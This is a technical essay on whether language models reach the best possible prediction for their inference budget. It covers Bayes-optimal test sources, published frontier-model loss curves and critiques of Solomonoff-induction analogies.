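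In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When they counted only FLOP, repeated sampling from small models reached high accuracy with the least compute. When they also counted memory reads, converted into equivalent FLOP for an Nvidia B200 chip, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer samples used less. Below that size, it was generally better to spend the budget on a larger model than on longer reasoning or more samples. Choosing models this way cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

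Sukthanker and Cameron's models show how much a comparison of inference budgets can depend on the unit. The unlooped 4-billion-parameter model uses about four times the FLOP per token and about five times the memory of the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model, but takes only 1.4 times as long to generate each token. It also scores 83%, compared with 48% for the looped model. The looped model may be the best choice on a phone with little memory, while a user who mainly cares about waiting time would prefer the larger one.

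We can therefore say whether a model is "optimal for its inference budget" only after specifying the unit of the budget, the task and the checker. In Problem B, the budget is measured in FLOP per token under a memory limit, the task is to give probabilities for the next token, and the predictions are checked against the actual text.

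## Experiments in which the best possible predictor is known

Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on natural text, so the experiments in the last two sections could only give a lower bound on how far a model falls short of it. When researchers design the process that generates the data, they can often calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction at every step and compare a network's predictions with it.

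### A source with two letters

In one possible experiment, a source produces only the letters A and B. The next letter is A with probability a after an A, and with probability b after a B. The experimenter picks a and b at random between 0 and 1 for each new sequence and keeps them secret.

Suppose a sequence begins AABAAABA. The source has had to follow an A five times so far, and it chose A three times and B twice. If all values of a were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule amounts to adding one to each count:

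> P(next letter is A) = (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 57%

This is the average value of a, given the evidence. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) uses a more general form of the rule for sources with more letters and longer memories.

To test a network, researchers train it on many of these sequences. Because a and b change with each sequence, the network can't memorise them and has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

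A network that counted letters but ignored their order would give A a probability of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%, because there are six As and two Bs. Its expected loss on the next letter would be 0.720 nats, compared with 0.683 for the Bayes-optimal predictor, so its excess loss would be 0.037 nats. Averaged over many sequences, the excess loss exactly equals the sum of the network's four gaps. On a small test set, a network can beat the Bayes-optimal predictor by luck, as happened occasionally in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which used a fixed set of 1,024 test sequences.

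Networks do make the mistake of ignoring the order. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), two-layer transformers trained on sources like this one first relied on overall letter frequencies. Their loss then barely improved for a long time, until a second sharp drop brought it close to the Bayes optimum. Someone who stopped training on the plateau could easily have mistaken that loss for the network's limit. The transformers learned much faster when the overall frequencies carried no information.

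### Where networks reach the optimum

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder version of this source. Up to 24 earlier symbols can affect the next one, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this source is context tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over all the rules the source might be following.

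The experiments compared five architectures: a transformer, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory), a plain recurrent network, a recurrent network with a stack for extra storage, and one with a tape. Each came in three sizes and was trained on about 16 billion symbols, in sequences of 256. Within every architecture, larger networks did better. The large transformer and the large LSTM matched the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the plain and tape networks did worst.

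Context tree weighting takes little compute. For each symbol, it updates the counts along one path through a tree, and that path has at most 25 nodes here. The exact predictor therefore fits easily within a neural network's inference budget, provided the budget includes enough memory to store the tree. The budget-optimal predictor is then as good as the Bayes-optimal one, so the computation gap is zero. Two of the networks reached the same loss as the Bayes-optimal predictor, so their other three gaps must also have been close to zero. Gradient descent can find a predictor about as good as any program, at least on a source this simple.

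The match held only for sequences as long as those in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs performed best. Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly blame how transformers encode each symbol's position.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call experiments of this kind "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of them, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the best possible predictor gives each a probability of 20%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, far too many to memorise.

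A second wind tunnel uses a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between states the observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. The network has to keep track of how likely each of five states is. In a third, it reads a list of pairs and must recall the partner of a given item. For the first two, Agarwal and colleagues report how far the entropy of the network's prediction was from that of the exact one, in bits:

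| Architecture | One-to-one mapping | Hidden states | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba (a newer recurrent design) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

Two different predictions can have the same entropy, so they also checked the full probabilities. Another transformer of about the same size, configured for the hidden-state task, had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits, and its probabilities diverged from the exact ones by about 0.0001 nats. On sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, its entropy error was almost 400 times larger but still small, at 0.029 bits.

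A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length and 1.79 bits on the longer sequences. Two networks can therefore look nearly optimal on the training source but behave very differently outside it.

The LSTM fails on hidden states even though the exact calculation is small. That calculation takes roughly a hundred arithmetic operations per symbol and has to store five probabilities, while an LSTM with 4.77 million parameters uses nearly ten million operations. The computation gap is zero, so the whole shortfall comes from the other three gaps. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture because they think its gates can't move probability between states correctly. But they used only one training procedure, and a different one might produce LSTM weights that work.

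### How a transformer updates its beliefs

Exact Bayesian updating seems poorly suited to a transformer. The correct belief about a hidden state after each token depends on the belief just before it, but attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of small transformers to find out how they handle this mismatch.

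Their source has three hidden states, each of which favours a different token. They trained transformers with a single layer, which consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step approximately computes

> belief = P(state) + the sum, over the tokens so far, of [P(state | that token alone) − P(state)]

Each token makes its own correction, as if the others weren't there. For example, take a state that almost never changes and emits its favoured token 60% of the time, with the other two tokens equally likely. If the network sees only that token, the probability of the state should rise as follows:

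| Favoured tokens seen | Sum of separate corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 82% |
| 3 | 113% | 93% |

The sum overcounts the evidence and eventually goes above 100%. The trained transformers correct this in the feed-forward step, which brings the result close to the exact Bayesian belief, though the network's overall calculation differs from the textbook one.

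When states do change, older tokens should count for less. If the source has probability x of moving to each of the other two states, a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, and the attention weights in the trained network decayed at about that rate.

With x = 0.5 the factor is −0.5. The source is never in the same state twice in a row, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with one attention head (one set of attention weights) predicted noticeably worse on such sources. A transformer with a second head, whose contributions point the opposite way, came close to the optimum.

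None of the one-head transformer's shortfall is a computation gap. An exact predictor for this source has to store three numbers and needs about 35 operations per token, while the transformer's layer has about 49,000 weights and so uses nearly 100,000 operations. The budget-optimal predictor is therefore Bayes-optimal. If Piotrowski and colleagues are right that a single head can't produce alternating signs, most of the shortfall is a program gap.

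### An optimum that training misses

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found a case in which much larger networks and longer training made almost no difference. Each sequence shows input-output pairs from a mapping on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the time the mapping is a rotation, which adds the same secret number to every input and wraps around after 15. Otherwise, it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The network has to infer which kind of mapping generated the sequence while predicting the next output.

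The exact probability that the mapping is a rotation rises to 94% after two pairs that fit the same rotation and to 99.5% after three, because an arbitrary mapping would rarely fit by chance. When each number had its own fixed token, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters was within 0.12 bits of the exact entropy on average, and one with 152 million parameters was within 0.005 bits.

They then changed which token stood for which number in every sequence and put a key at the start. The small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. A transformer with 316 million parameters had an error of 1.17 bits. More than tripling the training time of a 25-million-parameter transformer didn't help.

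We can check what the small network was doing by calculating the error of a predictor that rules out outputs that have already appeared and assigns equal probability to the rest, without ever detecting a rotation. Its average entropy error would be almost exactly 1.28 bits. For this kind of predictor, that error equals the excess loss, about 0.88 nats per prediction.

A good predictor only has to use the key to turn tokens into numbers, subtract to find the rotation, add it to the new input, and use the key again to find the output token. A conventional program could do this with very little computation, so the budget-optimal predictor is again Bayes-optimal.

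Dalal and colleagues also tested parts of the task separately. A transformer learned to read the key with 100% accuracy within 1,500 training steps. Another, which had to combine the key with addition, got only 18.6% right after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A network learned the task almost perfectly when the tokens were scrambled in the same way for every sequence, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle either.

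This looks like a large weights gap. A transformer of this size is probably large enough to perform all the steps, although nobody has written out weights that do so. If no such weights exist, the shortfall is a program gap instead. In both cases, a better predictor exists that uses the same inference compute, and neither making the model a hundred times larger nor training it longer produced that predictor.

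A network can sometimes predict well even when the tokens change in every sequence. In another test, the special mappings swapped numbers in pairs, so if 3 went to 8, 8 went to 3. A network can detect this by matching tokens, without knowing which numbers they represent. With new random tokens in every sequence and no key, the small transformer came within 0.009 bits of the exact entropy.

### When exact prediction may not fit

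In all these examples, exact prediction takes much less computation than the network uses. If exact prediction took more than the budget allowed, a network could be far from Bayes-optimal and still be the best predictor for its budget. The pseudorandom generators from the theory section are the extreme case, because the computation gap accounts for nearly all of a fast program's loss on their output.

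Data from random programs may be an intermediate case. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained their five architectures on the output of random programs in a language with seven instructions, running each program for up to 1,000 steps. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs. No computer can run it, so they instead calculated an upper limit on its loss from the length of the program that produced each sequence, after removing redundant instructions.

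All the architectures had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better. But the limit counts only one program per sequence, and including the other programs that produce the same output would lower the ideal predictor's loss by an unknown amount. Beating the limit is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs, but we can't tell from it how much they could still have improved.

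In *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction*, Wyeth (2025) ran the reverse experiment, testing whether language models trained on ordinary text can predict the output of random programs. Wyeth gave models from OpenAI's GPT-2 series 10,000 such outputs, written as zeros and ones separated by commas. The models easily beat predictors that use only the last few bits. A transformer trained specifically on random programs, for about a tenth as many steps as Grau-Moya and colleagues used, did only slightly better than the GPT-2 models.

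Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better, though they were slightly better on long sequences. Wyeth suggests that they may need more evidence to identify the kind of data. This one-week project used the same sort of loose limit, so it can't show how close any model came to the optimum.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs with up to 13 instructions in a five-instruction language and gave shorter programs more weight. This let them calculate exact probabilities for a program's next output from a few examples of its behaviour. They compared these probabilities with the answers from 105 language-model setups, including recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

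The best models answered 92% of the questions correctly, but their probabilities matched the exact ones poorly. In 78 of the 81 runs that reported probabilities, the model's probabilities were further from the exact values than those of a baseline that treats the output as random keystrokes. Among 32 models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, larger models tended to answer more questions correctly (rank correlation 0.39). Size had no detectable correlation with closeness to the exact probabilities (0.10), but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

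Ozelim and Zenil explain why this mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers told the models that a fixed program had produced the data, but not which language it was written in or how they had weighted the programs. A model with different assumptions would fail to match the target even if it updated those assumptions perfectly.

The researchers also chose tasks to cover a range of output lengths and difficulties, so the exact probabilities were no longer the best predictions for the test. On tasks that involved continuing a sequence, the exact probabilities had an average loss of 2.65 bits per token, compared with 1.59 for the random-keystroke baseline. The language model had a lower loss than the exact probabilities in 39 of 80 runs, so its distance from them does not measure excess loss.

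The way the models changed their answers is more informative. As they saw more examples, they lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, and they ended up wrong on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point. The exact predictor lost one for every nine it gained and always recovered by the last example. A predictor with different assumptions could also lose some correct answers, but this comparison doesn't depend on the exact size of the probabilities.

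Even a perfectly informed model might not have had enough computation. Running all 86 million programs for the full 1,024 steps would take up to 8.8 × 10¹⁰ steps, over 50 times the number of FLOP that a model with 0.8 billion parameters uses per token. A model could avoid most of this work by storing results in its weights, but then its predictions would also depend on how much it could store. Nobody has calculated the best predictor for a small model's computation budget per token, so we can't tell how much of the model's shortfall is a computation gap.

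Finding a program that predicts better with little computation still gives a lower bound on the shortfall. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, compared 26 versions of open language models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which counts how often each symbol has appeared and adds one half to each count. This rule is nearly the same as the one for the two-letter source, but it ignores order, so it takes almost no computation.

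The sequences used three digits. Every model did worse than the counting rule on its worst 24-symbol sequence, by 4.5 to 128 bits in total, with a median of 36.5. The effect of model size was unclear. One model family seemed to improve with size on a measure of how much a model favours simple patterns, and another seemed to get worse, but these trends changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits.

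Combining each model with the counting rule would remove most of these losses. A developer could start with a weight of 0.9 on the model and 0.1 on the rule, then shift weight towards whichever predicts better. By the same argument as Bushnaq's bound, the combination's total loss over a whole sequence would exceed the counting rule's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the original model's by at most 0.15 bits. So on these sequences, the models were not the best predictors for their inference compute. The gain on ordinary text would be tiny, because long runs of arbitrary digits are rare there.

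## The record of released frontier models

The experiments in the last three sections used small models or artificial data. Evidence about the largest models is harder to get because their developers rarely disclose sizes or losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their models going back several years.

### Two loss records

The first figures came from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) gave the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase, held out from training. Each figure is for the base model, before the reinforcement learning that turns it into an assistant. Pachocki's chart uses the term log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Pachocki hopes that developers will use loss to set common limits on the pace of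 AI development.

The first two figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| OpenAI base model | Loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
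| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

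Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later. The steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own curve. (This is Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer.) 机器之心 lists these values:

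| Anthropic base model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own text and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's figure of 0.225 therefore doesn't mean that its model predicts better than OpenAI's, at 0.732. A change of unit alone could produce a difference of this size. For example, if a token of code averages 3.4 bytes, 0.761 nats per token is 0.224 nats per byte. The choice of text also matters, since repetitive code is easier to predict than original code.

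Comparing percentage changes avoids the problem of different units, but not the problem of different text. From mid-2024 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 19% both from GPT-4o to OpenAI's unreleased model and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Anthropic's unreleased model.

The timing was different at Anthropic, where loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from then until November 2026. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of this difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

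### What a lower loss proves

OpenAI's unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732 nats, so the entropy of the company's code is at most about that, allowing for sampling error. GPT-4o, at 0.904, was therefore at least 0.17 nats worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor, although it was at the frontier when it came out in May 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra was at least 0.029 nats worse. The gap between the unreleased model and the Bayes-optimal predictor is unknown.

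The 0.17 nats is a lower bound on the sum of GPT-4o's four gaps. Only the data, weights and program gaps matter for Problem B, and the newer model is evidence about those only if it uses no more compute and memory per token than GPT-4o. In that case, GPT-4o was at least 0.17 nats from the best predictor for its inference budget. But if the newer model uses ten times as much compute, the computation gap could account for the whole difference, and GPT-4o could have been the best possible predictor for its budget. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size.

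Could larger models alone account for the fall? Epoch AI's refit of Hoffmann's formula gives a rough idea. On the training frontier, the reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.178) and the best model size grows as C^0.51. To get from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 with no improvement in the recipe, OpenAI would have needed these increases, depending on the floor E for its code:

| Assumed floor | Training compute | Model size |
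|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.6 | 34 times | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 830 times | 31 times |

These are only illustrations, because the exponents come from a different kind of text. But they show that the losses alone reveal little about what caused the fall. With a low floor, a modest increase in size is enough to explain it, but with a floor of 0.7 it is very hard to explain without a better recipe. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two explanations.

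According to 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for much of the improvement. That makes it less likely that scale explains all of the improvement, but it still leaves plenty of room for larger networks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with about 910 billion active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 290 billion at 200 tokens per parameter.

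The flat part of OpenAI's record, by contrast, may understate progress on Problem B. If GPT-5.2 costs much less per token than GPT-4 did, matching GPT-4's loss was real progress. Release dates also don't track model size. Mowshowitz describes GPT-4.5 as a larger model, and it had a lower loss than o3, which came out later.

### Open models of known size

Open models are better evidence here, because anyone can count their parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, studied how much performance developers get from each parameter. They first trained a series of small reference models with one recipe and fitted a scaling law to them. A second curve converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score. For any released model, they could then calculate its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and from that its density:

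> density = effective size / actual size

A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since early 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model can match the best one from a year earlier with about one eleventh of the parameters.

Developers now train small models on much more text than is compute-optimal, which explains part of the improvement but probably not all of it. Under Epoch AI's refit, a network trained on unlimited text can match a training-compute-optimal one at most about seven times its size, and the densing law implies a sevenfold improvement in about ten months. The rest must come from something else, which could be better text, distillation, a better architecture or training on material that resembles the benchmarks. Training on such material would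 raise scores without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. The densing law therefore shows that earlier models were far from the best available at their size on these tests, but it doesn't give the distance in nats.

Epoch AI's own index points the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. These are the scores of four open models with roughly 30 billion parameters:

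| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 106.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 |

All four use about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token by the 2N rule. Gemma 3 27B also scores about the same as Llama 3.1-405B, a model fifteen times its size that Meta released less than eight months earlier. LLaMA-33B clearly performed far below what a network of its size can achieve. However, the ECI doesn't hold the number of output tokens fixed, so some of a newer model's lead may come from longer answers.

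### Equal loss, unequal capability

Capability scores are also a poor substitute for loss, because the two can move separately. Kaplan makes this point with OpenAI's own models. 机器之心 reports their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, shown here next to Epoch AI's public scores:

| Model | Base-model loss | Anthropic's version | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
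| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's version and 18 on the public one. Epoch AI estimates that the best models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so the 18-point gap is about three years of progress at that rate. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores about ten points lower.

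Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's index. In 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an unreleased model from August had a lower loss (0.238) but also a lower score (175.8).

Most of this is expected, given how the companies train and test their models. They measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, often by writing out long chains of reasoning. This training can greatly improve the model's answers without changing the base model's loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity. Because o3 writes such chains, its lead over GPT-4o was not measured at a fixed budget per query, even if the two models cost the same per token.

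Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capability improves at a constant loss. He used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the training data, corrected for differences in tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), and fitted the ECI score as a linear function of loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than better base-model prediction. The fit leaves out model size, and newer models may write longer answers, so it is unclear how much of the 6.9 points would remain at a fixed inference budget.

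If loss reflects intelligence even partly, OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration in 2026 should have affected its models' capability scores, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break then. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many output tokens, and both indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens while the loss was flat, and more in prediction once it began to fall, so capability could have risen steadily throughout.

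METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. One could test it by limiting all the models to the same small number of output tokens. If it is right, scores should then follow the loss more closely, and GPT-4.5 might overtake o3.

### What happened in 2026

The break in OpenAI's loss could partly be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve's shape. The small sample matters less than it might seem, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses together.

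A change of tokenizer could distort the chart more. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, a model that would have scored 0.86 in the old units scores 0.905 in the new ones, even though it predicts the code as a whole equally well. The chart would then hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. The fall from 0.902 to 0.761 would still need an explanation, unless the tokenizer changed again.

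Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov got similar results on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, which suggests that the choice of text matters little for open models. Anthropic's loss also fell faster, which a flaw in OpenAI's test could not explain.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then released a model, code-named Spud, around March 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger training runs followed, using compute that had built up in the meantime. On this account, the average from GPT-4 to the unreleased model, about 0.048 a year, is a better guide to the underlying rate of progress than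 either of METR's two slopes. gw calls the catch-up explanation the null hypothesis to beat. It fits the flat years well and needs no new cause, but it relies on public remarks and outside estimates of how long training runs take.

Catching up and building larger models probably both contributed, but they affect Problem B differently. Two years of delayed research ideas would mostly narrow the data, weights and program gaps, while larger networks would raise the inference budget and so reduce the computation gap.

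AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that a recent speed-up in Anthropic's capability scores, which some people credit to coding agents, might instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI adopted a year earlier. On the ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. This is a good objection to treating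 capability scores as evidence that AI is speeding up research. It is a weaker objection to using loss curves that way, because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning.

The next few models should help separate these explanations. If OpenAI was mainly clearing a backlog of old ideas, its loss should start to level off once they run out. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall could continue or get steeper. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.732 in two and a half to four months at the 2026 rate, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate.

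## Arguments that treat frontier models as near-optimal agents

Some theorems about agents apply only to those that act as well as possible, or nearly so. Anyone who wants to use them to understand current models needs a reason to think that the models come close to that standard, and compute-optimal training can seem to provide one:

1. The model is on the training frontier.
2. So it is close to the best predictor for its inference budget.
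3. So it is close to the best agent for that budget.
4. So theorems about optimal agents describe it.

Several well-known texts support parts of this argument, although none of those discussed below makes all four claims.

### From the frontier to the best predictor

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models available, and such a model may not be training-compute-optimal. Gopher, for example, was a leading model but too large for its training budget. Outsiders can't check whether the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are training-compute-optimal, because the companies rarely disclose model sizes. Overtraining, which is now normal for small models, moves a model away from the training-compute optimum but closer to the best predictor for its inference budget.

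Even if a model is exactly on the frontier, the second claim doesn't follow. Under Hoffmann's formula, the data gap alone is about half of such a model's reducible loss, and the weights and program gaps may add to it. On artificial sources, transformers sometimes matched the best possible predictor and sometimes did much worse. Nobody knows which of these cases ordinary text resembles more.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to OpenAI's GPT-3, Gwern (2020) makes the best-known argument that a model trained to predict everything people write must end up close to ideal prediction. A model first learns how often each letter occurs, then words, then grammar. Each stage removes easy errors and leaves harder ones, until the model can improve only by working out what the text is about. Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

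This is a claim about what ideal prediction would require. Gwern doesn't say that GPT-3 had reached that ideal, and judges that progress up to then was "not even half way there in terms of absolute likelihood loss". Gwern also explains that the idea could have failed in practice, because learning to reason from text might have taken more text than exists, impossibly large networks or a different architecture. Gwern compares the idea with algorithms that solve every problem in theory but need "computers bigger than the universe".

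Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that larger models would keep gaining abilities, and later models have done so. If anything, this steady improvement suggests that the models had room to improve, so it isn't evidence that any of them is close to the optimum. Some writers on AI safety go further than Gwern and argue that predicting human text perfectly would take superhuman general intelligence. Their claim is about a perfect predictor, and it can be true even if every existing model is far from perfect.

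### Language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction

Young and Witbrock (2024) compare existing models directly with Solomonoff induction, the ideal average over all programs. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, they explore the hypothesis that transformers "approximate Solomonoff Induction better than any other extant sequence prediction method". This hypothesis is about present models, but it only ranks transformers against other existing methods, and the best of these could still be a poor approximation.

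They give two main reasons for it. First, neural networks can in principle imitate any program, given enough memory and precision. Second, a randomly initialised network seems to contain many useful smaller networks, which training could strengthen much as Solomonoff induction shifts weight towards programs that predict well.

Young and Witbrock also report evidence against it. Transformers generalise well on patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, but less well on patterns that need more memory. They also note that the transformers in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments failed on long sequences. They therefore suggest that a transformer may be closer to an average over simpler machines than to an average over all programs.

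Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make a stronger claim about present models. They describe a model's next-token probability as "essentially a computable approximation to Solomonoff's inductive inference", and support this with a construction:

1. Use the trained model to compress a text x. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the code.
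2. Write a program that contains this code, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. It reconstructs x and then continues it.
3. Add up 2^(−length) over the programs for all possible seeds, and call the total M̄(x).

M̄(x) sums over only some of the programs that Solomonoff's M(x) sums over, so it can't be larger than M(x). Lowering the model's loss shortens the code and raises M̄(x), which brings it closer to M(x).

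All of this also holds if we replace the language model with a very bad predictor, such as a program that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The construction still works, and M̄(x) is still below M(x). But after a long run of 010101, Solomonoff induction is almost certain of the next digit, while the replacement still gives it 50%. Wan and Mei's proof shows that predictions based on M̄ match those of whatever model went into the construction, but it doesn't limit how far those predictions can be from predictions based on M. The theorem covers only a "sufficiently trained" model, without defining how much training is sufficient.

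The construction also treats the model's weights as part of the universal machine that runs the programs, so the weights don't count toward program length. For a model like Chinchilla, counting them would make every program about 10¹² bits longer. M is always defined relative to a particular machine, so including the weights in the machine makes M depend on the model.

Sterkenburg (2026) makes a general version of this objection in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any predictor a computer can run, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. We therefore can't infer how good a language model is from the fact that it counts as an approximation.

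Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, has two further objections to using Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" for machine learning:

- The standard isn't unique. Each universal machine gives a different version of Solomonoff induction, and the usual results guarantee agreement between versions only up to a constant, which can be arbitrarily large. Choosing one version requires an argument from outside the theory.
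- What makes Solomonoff induction attractive is that its predictions eventually become correct on every source that a computer can simulate. No computable predictor has this property, so every approximation loses it. The theory doesn't show which approximations are better in the short run.

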